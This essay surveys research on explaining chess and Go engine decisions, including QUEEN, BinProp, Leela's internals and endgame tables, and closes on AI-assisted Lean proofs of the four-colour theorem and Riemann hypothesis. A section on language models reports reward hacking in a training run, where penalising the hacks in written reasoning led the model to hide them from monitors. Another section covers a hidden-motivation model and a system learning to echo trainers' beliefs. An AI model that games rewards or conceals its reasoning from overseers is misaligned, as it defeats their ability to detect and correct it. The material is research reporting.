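| | First move sound | Whole line sound |
|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% |

QUEEN is clearly better than Gemini at choosing the first move, but its lead on whole lines is small enough to be chance. In about 23% of the puzzles, QUEEN recommended a sound move but justified it with a line that contained a mistake.

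GPT-5.6 Sol, given Stockfish's best lines, rated the prose of each explanation from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 3.51 for the moves it discussed, level with Sol's own explanations, but 2.76 for its use of chess concepts, against Sol's 3.61. On the concept scale, a 3 already means serious errors about the themes of the position. For example, one of QUEEN's published explanations describes a Black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although no knight starts there.

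This weakness probably comes from the training method. Stockfish checks the moves in every round, but nothing checks the descriptions. The merging model is not allowed to add analysis, so it can pass on a false description. The scores are also uncertain, because the judge was one of the competitors and had written QUEEN's first examples.

QUEEN did not need those examples to become strong. In another version, a program wrote the first explanations from templates, using features from Stockfish's old handcrafted evaluation. The program also included tempting mistakes, suggested by a network that imitates weak human players, and showed how they fail. This version started at 2115. After three rounds it had reached 2497, compared with 2346 for the main version.

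Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN merely copies Leela's move and adds a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose Leela's move only 46.2% of the time, so it often justifies a move that Leela would not have played. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions* (2026) found that language models more generally can give plausible explanations that are neither correct nor consistent with their moves.

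### Properties that hold after one move and not the other

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) defines an explanation of why one move is better than another as a property that is true after one move and false after the other, such as "the opponent's king is under pressure". Each property is a short program that returns true or false for any board, so a computer can test it on positions that the program's author never saw.

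Their method, BinProp, first builds a collection of such properties. A language model proposes 100 properties, one at a time, and the system tests each on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For instance, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The system keeps a property if the two percentages differ by more than one percentage point and the property doesn't largely repeat a better one. To explain a move, BinProp selects up to three properties that fit sample positions reached after that move and after a weaker one.

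The test uses 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps a modest advantage and the weaker move loses it. Stockfish plays on from both moves until the position is quiet. The model sees four of the resulting positions for each move, and the score depends on 24 others:

- eight that follow the best move and keep the advantage, where the property should be true
- eight that follow the weaker move, where it should be false
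- eight that begin with the best move but lose the advantage through a later slip, where it should also be false

The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. The first property below is adapted from the paper, and the counts are invented:

| Property | Advantage kept | Weaker move | Later slip | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black has a pawn on d6 | 8 of 8 right | 8 of 8 right | 0 of 8 right | 0% |
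| A White bishop attacks a square next to Black's king | 7 of 8 right | 8 of 8 right | 6 of 8 right | 75% |

The pawn stays on d6 whether or not White keeps the advantage, so the advantage can't consist of the pawn being there, even though averaging the three accuracies would give the pawn property 67%.

Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 3.1% when asked directly for properties and 29.6% with BinProp. Its direct answers included "White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5". All eight models scored higher with BinProp, although one model's gain could be due to chance. An older commentary system by Jaechang Kim and colleagues uses probes on Leela to select five concepts for a language model to write about. With Fable 5 as the language model, that system scored 5.1%.

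BinProp's score of 29.6% does not mean that it explained 30% of the moves. A rule that tossed a coin for every board would score higher, about 35% on average. Real properties can do worse than a coin because they tend to be true of a whole group of similar boards or of none, and failure on one group brings the score to zero. Some of BinProp's gain might come from properties that simply vary more from board to board, since 19 of Fable 5's 20 properties combine several ideas.

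The score also appears to reflect chess knowledge. Press and Golubev used sets of ten properties to predict which of two continuations Stockfish would prefer. Sets with higher scores gave better predictions, with a correlation of 0.66.

They also asked 15 titled players, mostly FIDE Masters, to choose between a BinProp explanation and a direct one from the same model. The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. Two players who saw the same pair chose the same explanation only 63% of the time. But 13 of the 15 chose the higher-scoring explanation more often than the lower-scoring one, which is better evidence that the score measures something players value.

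BinProp also raised every model's score in Go and shogi, with Fable 5 going from 15.9% to 31.4% in Go. In draughts it helped seven models, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%. The researchers applied it to AlphaGo's move 37 and found three properties that were true after that move and false after three alternatives. They used one continuation per move and had a few dozen properties to choose from, so some were likely to fit by luck.

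### Truth, strength and ideas that carry over

An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. "The queen is on e4" would pass ACT-Eval's factual check without giving any reason to put it there. QUEEN's rating and puzzle results would be the same if it wrote no prose. A BinProp property may hold in many positions and still not help a player decide what to do next.

A study that measured something more practical shows how far these qualities can diverge. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, gave a language model a small tree of Stockfish's lines and asked it to write a plan that covered several replies. Thirty university students then played puzzles with the plan, with a solution from a children's chess book, or with no help. The opponent tried up to three replies at each turn and continued with the one the student handled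 worst. Stockfish estimated the student's winning chances at the end:

| Help given | Opponent plays the main line | Opponent tries several replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Model's plan | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Best possible | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The plans clearly helped. The students did slightly better with the model's plan on the main line, but slightly better with the book's solution when the opponent could deviate.

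However, when Press and Golubev had Fable 5 write plans by the same method, the plans scored only 2.4% on their test of properties. Press and Golubev used quieter positions than the puzzles, so the two results are not directly comparable, but advice can apparently help in one position without containing an idea that applies to others. General ideas can also be of little use without moves. In another test by Cui and colleagues, the language model o3 scored 0.622 without help, 0.611 with a list of concepts such as "fork", and 0.813 with a written plan.

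### Whether anyone learns

ACT-Eval, QUEEN's evaluation and BinProp's score do not measure whether a learner later plays better without the explanation. Cui's students had the plan in front of them while they played, so their results do not measure this either.

Das and Chernova (2020) measured this in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*. Sixty non-expert players practised simple endgames for three days. Each day they played three games without help, three with the help assigned to their group, and three without help again. One group received no help, and a second saw the best move highlighted. A third also got a sentence based on the largest factors in Stockfish's evaluation, such as king danger or a passed pawn. The fourth got sentences that could also mention captures, checks and checkmates, which the researchers added by hand.

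The fourth group won significantly more of its unaided games than the groups with no help or only highlighted moves. The third group did not, and showing only the best move made no significant difference either. So words helped these players, but each group had only about 15 people, and the difference between the two kinds of sentence was not significant. The method also depended on a version of Stockfish that evaluated positions using named factors, which the sentences could quote. A network like AlphaZero's has no such named factors.

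*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to imitate individual students, which avoided the cost of recruiting learners. The simulated chess players chose the same move as the real player about half the time, and usually accepted a tutor's correction. The researchers used such a simulator to train a chess tutor, which expert players rated above two alternatives. The ratings are encouraging, but they don't establish that real students learn more from the tutor.

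In another experiment, ratings did not show which explanations taught people something. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught forks and pins to people recruited online. During practice, one group read informative sentences such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", another read empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got only the recommended moves. On new puzzles without help, the informative group scored 0.129, the empty group 0.102 and the third group 0.110, on a scale that rewards speed and few mistakes. Only the difference between the informative and empty groups was significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how well they thought the advice explained the moves. The researchers excluded 163 of 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, too slow or too full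 of errors. People wrote all the sentences, so the experiment didn't test whether a machine could write equally good ones. Like the ratings here, the titled players' choices in the BinProp study don't establish which explanations would make someone play better.

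## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A comment on a move can describe the board correctly but be wrong about why the engine chose the move. BinProp selects properties that fit the boards reached after a move, and QUEEN often defends moves that Leela would not have played, so neither gives a causal account of Leela's choice. A fact-checker like ACT-Eval can't detect this error because it compares the comment with the position and doesn't examine the engine's internals.

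### Lines chosen to agree with a verdict

One argument about AlphaGo suggests that asking a program for reasons could produce convincing explanations that have little to do with its judgement. It runs as follows:

1. AlphaGo's search is easy to follow, because it consists of board positions in order. The network's estimate is more like a feeling. It depends on a huge number of past games, and nobody can say how particular games led to it.
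2. The program can therefore show people part of its reasoning, but not the most important part.
3. A programmer could easily add a routine that looks for a few continuations that agree with the network's estimate and shows only those.
4. The continuations might well persuade the person who sees them.
5. But they did not cause the estimate, which existed before the routine ran. The person would still have only a superficial idea of why the program judges the position as it does.

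Human experts may do something similar when they reach a conclusion by intuition and then think of a respectable argument for it. If someone refutes the argument, the expert usually keeps the conclusion, since it never depended on the argument. Sometimes, though, the expert abandons a good judgement because the argument for it was weak. A Go master who played only the moves with the best arguments would become a worse player.

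The second step is the most doubtful. AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by more than 2,000 points without its search, so the search contributes a substantial part of its strength, and researchers have since found look-ahead inside Leela's network. But the last three steps don't depend on the second. They require only a routine that picks lines of play because they agree with a verdict.

Such lines prove little. Suppose White wins 80% of continuations if the position is good and 20% if it is bad, and the routine plays out 100 continuations and shows three that White wins. It will almost certainly find three in either case, so they are almost no evidence that the position is good. Three wins in continuations picked at random would be much better evidence, because they are 64 times as likely if the position is good ($0.8^3 = 0.512$) as if it is bad ($0.2^3 = 0.008$).

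### Why a complete proof escapes the argument

When the stated reasons are a complete proof, they justify the program's judgement whatever caused it. The queen sacrifice on g8 forces mate whether the policy gave it a probability of 0.02 or 0.9, and the proof is valid even if the program found it long after choosing the move. The prover can also choose which winning moves to include without weakening the proof, because the checker rejects any proof that omits one of the opponent's replies.

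A few selected lines don't have this protection, because the routine can leave out the reply that refutes the move. In the mate in five with 30 replies at each turn, three lines cover three of the 810,000 possibilities. Before anyone discovered the attack on KataGo's ring of stones, the program could have produced many sensible continuations in which the ring survived. Anyone convinced by them would have been relying on KataGo to pick out the replies that mattered, when its ability to do so was what needed checking.

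Selected lines are more useful if a sceptic chooses the opponent's moves, as in a debate. The program could also present its estimate as an estimate, along with its track record. "In earlier positions with this evaluation, White scored 80%" is a valid reason to expect White to do well, though it doesn't explain why. But such a record describes typical positions, so it may not apply to an unusual one like the ring.

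### A winning move that the network drops

In the 8,648 puzzles described earlier, Sandmann and colleagues found that an intermediate layer of Leela's network ranked the winning move first and the final output did not. So in these puzzles the network did not have a single judgement that an explanation could match or fail to match, although the argument about AlphaGo depends on there being one.

To find out which moves rank highest at an intermediate layer, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the part of the network that produces move probabilities. This gives a complete policy for each of the 15 layers. Most of the reversals happen in the last processing step, which works on each square separately. The winning move still ranked first just before that step in 63.4% of the collected positions.

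To check whether an intermediate layer might rank the right move first by luck, the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments described earlier. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the final output gave the right move a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the one attention entry that carries information back from the square of the third ply lowered this to 1.0%. In 61.6% of the positions, cutting this entry had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together. A probe identified the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

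So look-ahead was working and pointed to the right move, but it was not the only support for that move. The researchers also examined positions where look-ahead was clearly present and the second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. Cutting the entry removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these positions. In the rest, something else was enough to keep it there.

In 87.3% of the positions, the winning line involves a sacrifice. To test whether the network drops such moves because it prefers safety, the researchers first measured how much each layer favours a concept. If $\pi(m)$ is the probability that a layer gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the concept's value, the layer's preference is

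$$\sum_m \pi(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of White's king by 40 hundredths of a pawn and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a layer gives the sacrifice 80% and the quiet move 20%, its preference for king safety is the weighted average, −30. If a later layer reverses the percentages, the preference rises to 0. In Leela, the preferences for a safe king and for fewer threats from the opponent grew over the later layers.

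The researchers then found the direction in the network's activity that strengthens such a preference in ordinary play, and pushed the activity the opposite way. The most effective push, in the second-to-last layer, made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. The researchers had chosen the concept, layer and strength using other puzzles, so this figure doesn't come from fitting the method to these positions. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

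This is good evidence that caution contributes to the error, but the push did more than restore solutions that later layers had overturned. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it made the network solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. Among the puzzles the network had failed, the push fixed 62.4% of those that an earlier layer had solved and 34.4% of those that no layer had. These percentages imply that no layer had solved nearly half of the 519. The push seems to make the network bolder in general, which often happens to help.

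### What a faithful explanation of the quiet move would be

Suppose the network, playing without search, rejects a winning sacrifice for a quiet move that protects its king. A commentator who assumes the choice was sensible might explain that the sacrifice doesn't work. That is false, and it is also a poor explanation of the choice, since the network's own look-ahead supported the sacrifice.

"The move keeps the king safe" is better. It may be true of the board, and the experiments suggest that a preference for safety helped to produce the move. But it leaves out the most surprising part, which a more faithful explanation would include: "An earlier layer ranked the winning sacrifice first, and the last layers replaced it, probably because of a general preference for safe play." Even this is uncertain for a single move, because the push failed to restore the solution in 28.3% of the positions.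 To support it in a particular case, an experimenter would have to make the push in that position and see whether the sacrifice returned.

Such an explanation shows that the quiet move is a mistake, so training a commentary system to give convincing reasons would teach it to avoid explanations like this one.

The network's value output ranks the winning move above the policy's choice in 97.0% of the positions. The network had not made this comparison when the policy selected its move, because the comparison requires two further evaluations, one of the position after each move.

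Training on these positions would not have taught the network caution either. Sandmann and colleagues ran on them the search that produces Leela's training data, and the winning move received the most visits in 99.4% of cases. The positions probably never came up in training. The last layers apply a preference that usually helps. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the last layer raised the rating from 1670 to 2268. A full causal account of the mistake would have to include the fact that the processing that spoils these puzzles also makes the network much better at chess.

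### Asking about the board

A system might give more reliable answers if people asked it about the board rather than about itself. One proposal is to train AlphaZero to answer questions about positions while it learns to play, with people supplying or grading the answers. The aim is for it to report what it has worked out about a position, even when its trainers could not have worked it out themselves. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

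Under this proposal, the system would describe the current position and the positions its search considered. It could report that a group of stones can be captured, or that an attack fails against a certain reply. Nobody would expect it to explain why it chose a move or what it was "thinking". If someone had secretly trained it to blunder in certain circumstances, accurate answers about the board would probably not reveal this.

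The system would not be a teacher either, because someone who knows nothing about Go can't ask whether a group is alive, and the network may contain nothing that would be meaningful to them. The trainers have to understand the concepts in their questions, because their answers and explanations fix what the words mean. They should also be much weaker players than the network, or the experiment would not show whether a system can report things its trainers don't know. Amateurs would do, perhaps even fairly weak ones.

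In Leela's puzzles, asking about the board could be more useful than asking about the move. If a player asked "Does the sacrifice force mate?", a system that reported the information in its middle layers might answer yes even though its policy played a quiet move. The player would learn that the quiet move was wrong and could check the mate on the board. The answer would not explain why the network rejected the sacrifice, but most players would probably rather know about the mate.

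Many questions about Go don't need this method. If a short argument or a long calculation can settle whether a group lives, two copies of the system can debate it in front of the amateur. The cases are difficult when the network's estimate is good but neither copy can break it down into steps the amateur can judge.

### Learning what the judge believes

Training on people's answers has a serious flaw, because the system can get a high score either by reporting what it has worked out about the board or by predicting what the trainer would say. When the trainer is right, both methods give the same answer.

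Suppose amateurs label 1,000 positions by whether a group is safe, and they mislabel 50 that the network judges correctly. A system that reports its own judgement matches 950 labels, while one that predicts the amateurs' answers matches all 1,000, so training favours the second. Removing the 50 mislabelled positions would leave the two tied at 950, so training would still not favour the truthful system. Which one it produces might depend on which is easier for the network to learn.

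This flaw is hard to notice in use, because the system would answer well wherever people could check it. Elsewhere it would repeat their mistakes. If amateurs mistakenly believed that a group was safe, a system that predicts their answers would agree with them, even if its own activity contained the refutation. Asking it for reasons as well would not help much, since it could learn to predict which reasons people would accept.

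Researchers could test for this in chess endgames by training the system on answers from weak players, then asking it about positions that those players misjudge and for which a tablebase gives the correct result. If its answers match the tablebase, the system is reporting something better than the players' opinions, whereas if they match the players' answers, it has learned to imitate them. A match with the tablebase would be encouraging, but it would not show that the system's answers about the middlegame can be trusted. No tablebase covers the middlegame, and the network may represent those positions in ways that don't match the concepts in the question.

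### Evidence from language models

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can look like an account of what caused the answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of what can happen when this text is also scored during training. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score through an unintended shortcut) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

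Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that over the course of training, the model used words related to hacking 61% less often, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, someone relying on the written reasoning would have missed about 11 out of 100 hacks at the start and 46 out of 126 at the end.

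In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence about hacking. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google's policy, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. Similarly, rewarding a game-playing system's explanations for how they read could change what the system writes without changing how it chooses moves.

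Written reasoning can also become less informative without any such penalty. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A stronger model may need to write down less of its reasoning. Leela's policy is an extreme case because it finds whole mating lines without writing any reasoning.

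Anthropic has therefore worked on reading a model's internal activity directly and turning it into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such method, which uses three copies of a language model:

1. The first copy, which training leaves unchanged, processes some text, and the researchers record its internal activity at one point.
2. The second copy receives this activity and writes a description of it.
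3. The third copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity.

The score is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original, and the second and third copies train together to raise it. No person judges whether a description sounds convincing, which removes one incentive to produce descriptions that match what people already believe.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the second copy only has to write something from which the third can reconstruct the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Some descriptions include details that never appeared in the text the model was reading. Those errors are easy to catch by checking the text, but a false statement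 about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

The descriptions contain useful information. In one test, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated investigator to find it. The investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% with only other tools. In Lindsey's assessment in December 2026, tools that turn internal activity into text had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

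Applying this method to Leela would require a separate language model, because Leela cannot produce text. QUEEN has shown that a language model can learn to read Leela's activity. Chess would make some of the descriptions easier to check. Researchers can use the rules to confirm that a rook move to h4 gives mate, and they can alter the activity on h4 to see whether the network's choice depends on it. Checking a description such as "prefers safety" would require an experiment like the one by Sandmann and colleagues, repeated in the position it describes.

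## Solutions too large for a person to grasp

An accurate description of what a network computed helps a person only if it is short enough to take in. One argument holds that some skills have no such description:

1. The skill consists of a very large number of small regularities, none of which matters much alone.
2. No general principle connects them, so an accurate description has to list them all and is very long.
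3. People can use only short descriptions.
4. So any description that a person can use leaves out most of the skill.

If this is right, better probes and better commentary won't solve the problem.

The argument that a solution is too large for a person to grasp depends heavily on the program's skill being spread evenly over many regularities. Suppose a program evaluates a position by adding up 20,000 features of the board, each multiplied by a weight, and the features vary independently and by similar amounts. If all the weights are the same size, a commentator who names 20 features accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the evaluation. But if the second-largest weight is half the largest, the third is a third of it, and so on, the top 20 features account for 97%, even though the evaluation still has 20,000 terms.

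The evidence from Leela is mixed. Its failure to choose the mate in one depended heavily on a single feature for a pawn, but its reasoning pathways contain many other features and differ from move to move. A single move may therefore have a fairly short explanation even if there is no short explanation of how Leela chooses moves in general.

### Knowing everything a Go program knows

One challenge is to understand all the Go knowledge contained in the best Go program, which is impossible according to the argument. Someone who succeeded could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an opponent who mirrors its moves. They could also write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's numbers. The challenge applies to the best program of the day, so people's understanding has to keep up as programs improve, although understanding an earlier champion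 would earn a silver medal.

A common objection is that nobody has defined what it means for a Go program to know something. One possible test is whether a person can predict all its moves. They could pass by running a second copy or working through the program's arithmetic by hand, but neither would teach them much about Go. If the rules forbid both, they have to play as well as the program and also reproduce its mistakes, which is harder than being the best player in the world. The program's knowledge might also be a sum of 20,000 features whose weights happen to predict wins best. Someone could learn this and still find no further reason for any particular weight.

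A weaker version of the challenge requires only answers on demand. Either a system would answer any question about what the program has learned, or people would have an enormous object and could look up any part of it. An endgame tablebase is already such an object. Nobody can know the whole table, but anyone can understand the entry "White wins from this position". Solution trees and Lean proofs are similar.

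People often need only the part of a solution that bears on their question, which weakens the argument that a solution too large to grasp can't be explained. But they still have to think of the question. A Go player could have asked KataGo about thousands of positions without ever asking about one with a ring around a small group of stones. An entry may also be easy to read but give no reason, as in the tablebase.

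Another version would turn the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professionals. The course could leave out details of the network that have nothing to do with Go and use concepts the players already have. A single sentence such as "This corner shape is better than everyone thought" changes how a player judges many positions. The course would lose some of the program's knowledge, but its success could be measured by how much the players improved.

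The claim that people can use only short descriptions is right about what they can learn from an explanation, but much less so about what they can learn from training. In 1973 Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a chess master has learned between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces. People can therefore remember many small regularities, but they learn them over years of practice. A 2,000-hour course could cover 40,000 positions at three minutes each.

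Go may suit such a course better than chess. Strong chess programs get much of their advantage from tactics that work only in one exact position, while Go programs seem to get more of theirs from better judgement of shapes and the whole board. That judgement may be easier to teach, although it could depend on details that look arbitrary to people.

### What people have learned from endgame tables

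Chess endgame tables are a good test of the argument because they give the result of every position in an ending under perfect play, and people have been trying to learn from them since the 1970s.

A solution can be too large for a person to grasp and still have a short description. A full endgame table can take up terabytes, but a programmer can write the rules of chess and the method of working backwards from checkmate in a few hundred lines, and a computer can rebuild the table from them. AlphaZero's network also has a fairly short description, consisting of the training program and the random numbers it used. Neither description helps a player at the board, because unpacking it takes far too much computation.

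Most conceivable tables don't have even this kind of description. A table that marks 1,000 positions as won or not won contains 1,000 bits, so there are $2^{1000}$ possible tables. Fewer than $2^{900}$ descriptions are shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one table in $2^{100}$ has a description that short. But we can conclude little about chess from this, because its tables follow from a few rules and aren't random.

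The British AI researcher Donald Michie used the term "human window" to describe the limits on how much a person can remember and how much they can calculate before each move. The full table requires too much memory, and the program that rebuilds it requires too much calculation. A usable method has to lie between them, with few enough rules to remember and little enough calculation to carry out.

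For king and rook against king, such a method exists. Without mirror images, the table has about 28,000 positions with Black to move. Ivan Bratko, who worked with Michie, replaced it with a short list of goals for White, to try in this order:

1. Give checkmate within two moves.
2. Use the rook to shrink the area in which the Black king can move.
3. Bring the White king closer.
4. Make a waiting move that gives up none of this.
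5. Place the rook so that it separates the two kings.

White looks a few plies ahead for a move that achieves the first available goal without losing the rook. This method leaves out nearly all of the table's information about which win is fastest but keeps what a player needs to win. It always wins, though it often takes more moves than the table's fastest win, which never takes more than 16. The machine-checked proofs of a king-and-rook strategy described earlier build on this method.

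Bratko and colleagues in Ljubljana later did something similar for king, bishop and knight against king, an ending that many good players fail to win. A program learned rules from the table, and a chess expert looked at the cases where the rules failed and explained what was missing. The program used each explanation to improve its rules. The result was again a list of goals that a person could learn, but producing it took a lot of expert work as well as the table.

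How the rules are organised can matter as much as how many there are. In the 1980s Alen Shapiro, a student of Michie's, studied an ending in which a pawn one step from promotion faces a rook. A learning program could classify the 3,196 types of position correctly with one large tree of yes-or-no questions, but chess players couldn't make sense of it, partly because it lacked intermediate concepts. Shapiro then had an expert divide the problem into smaller ones, such as whether the rook can safely capture the pawn, and the program learned a small tree for each that players could read.

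Two bishops against a knight proved much harder. Most authorities had believed since the nineteenth century that the defender could draw by reaching a certain fortress. In 1983 Ken Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves. John Roycroft, an expert on composed endgames, studied the table's play at length in work with Michie and Bratko. Roycroft could divide the win into phases, but for a long part of it the pieces manoeuvre in the open without visible progress. Nobody found a simple rule for choosing the moves there.

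The English grandmaster John Nunn took a more practical approach in three books on endgame tables in the 1990s. He looked for positions in which either side would do worse if it had to move. Much of the play in an ending is an attempt to reach such a position with the opponent to move, so a player who knows the important ones can often work out the rest. Nunn also gave general rules and their exceptions. The books improved strong players' knowledge of common endings without trying to explain every entry in the tables.

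Even a strong player can learn only part of a solution this large, though that part may be enough to win. In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen against Thompson's program, which defended with a rook and a complete table. Browne could have won in 31 moves from the starting position, but he failed to win within the 50 that the rules allowed. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again and won the rook on the fiftieth move.

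People have learned almost nothing from some endgame tables. In the 1990s Lewis Stiller calculated that a rook and knight can need 243 moves to make the decisive capture against two knights. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster would understand such play no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. A short, usable method might still exist. Nobody has proved otherwise, and few people have a reason to look for one because this ending almost never occurs.

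### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians also argued about solutions that nobody can take in when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Appel and Haken's computer spent over 1,000 hours checking cases that nobody could have checked by hand.

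The plan of the proof is short. If some map needs five colours, there is a smallest such map. Appel and Haken found a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and proved that this smallest map must contain at least one of them, but also that it cannot contain any of them. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours.

A country with only three neighbours is a simple example of an arrangement that can be ruled out. If the smallest map that needs five colours had such a country, shrinking it to nothing would leave a smaller map that could be coloured with four. The country's neighbours would use at most three of those colours, leaving one free for the country when it is put back. Euler's formula shows that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If a country with five neighbours were as easy to rule out, the proof would fit on a page. Alfred Kempe thought in 1879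 that it was, and nobody found his mistake for 11 years.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-color theorem had changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through it and see that it is right. Nobody could do this for the computer's part, so accepting it meant trusting evidence that the machine worked. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius named Simon, whose proofs eventually become too long for anyone to follow. The others begin to accept steps in proofs because "Simon says" so, and Tymoczko asked how trusting a computer was different.

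Paul Teller replied that surveyability is part of how people check a proof, and had never been part of what makes something a proof. A computer, in his view, only gives people another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, which mathematicians trust because they have evidence that people calculate reliably.

Teller's distinction seems right, and it is even more persuasive now that a small proof checker can check every step. Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. Simon asks to be trusted about the result, whereas we need to trust Lean only about the rules of logic.

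But William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in 1994 that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof. He also described how, as a young mathematician, he quickly proved many results in one field of geometry but did not convey the ideas behind them well. Other mathematicians left the field, partly because they thought he was finishing it off. A person can therefore also produce proofs faster than others can learn from them.

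The four-colour theorem still lacks the kind of proof Thurston had in mind. A later team cut the list to 633 arrangements, but their proof follows the same plan and still needs a computer. In interviews summarised in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, Terence Tao uses the theorem as an example of a solved problem that still has no conceptually clear explanation. No one has found such an explanation in fifty years, which is some evidence that one may not exist, though far from a proof.

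### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis raised the same question on a much larger scale. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers $s$ above 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis states that all its zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how accurately a standard formula estimates the number of primes. Below a million, the formula gives about 78,628 primes and there are 78,498, so the error is 130. The hypothesis guarantees that the error is below 550 here, and that it never grows much faster than the square root of the limit.

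On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof found with the company's model Claude, without a paper explaining the argument. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Alpöge set the direction of the work but acknowledged not fully understanding some of the proof's methods, which came from outside Alpöge's specialty.

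Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files without errors, and the independent checkers nanoda and con-leche accepted the proof in about 28 and 3 minutes, respectively. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection, done to check for tampering, reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof.

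The checkers also confirmed that the theorem was the right one, since its statement is identical to the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Specialists had reviewed that definition in advance, so an error in translating the hypothesis into Lean was unlikely. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but its rules require publication and a two-year wait.

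Within two days, mathematicians had excellent reason to believe the hypothesis but almost no idea why it was true. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł objects that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it.

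A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 16 years to finish the code. Alpöge said a written version would run to 250,000 pages, and some reports repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted three days later that this had been a joke, and that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

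The first attempts to shorten the proof failed. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes a volunteer project that tried to delete everything the main theorems didn't use. This removed at most about 8%, and the result never compiled. The project also found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the proof, while the rest built the tools for it, including established theories missing from Lean's library.

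On 25 November, five days after the original announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines, also written by Claude. They had expanded the definitions to turn the proof into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications, and then grouped the steps into definitions again. Expanding the proof can expose redundancy that deleting unused code would miss. For example, if one file converts a length from metres to feet and another converts it back, both conversions are in use, and the redundancy is visible only when they are side by side. Some parts also needed entirely new arguments, one of which removed the need for everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory.

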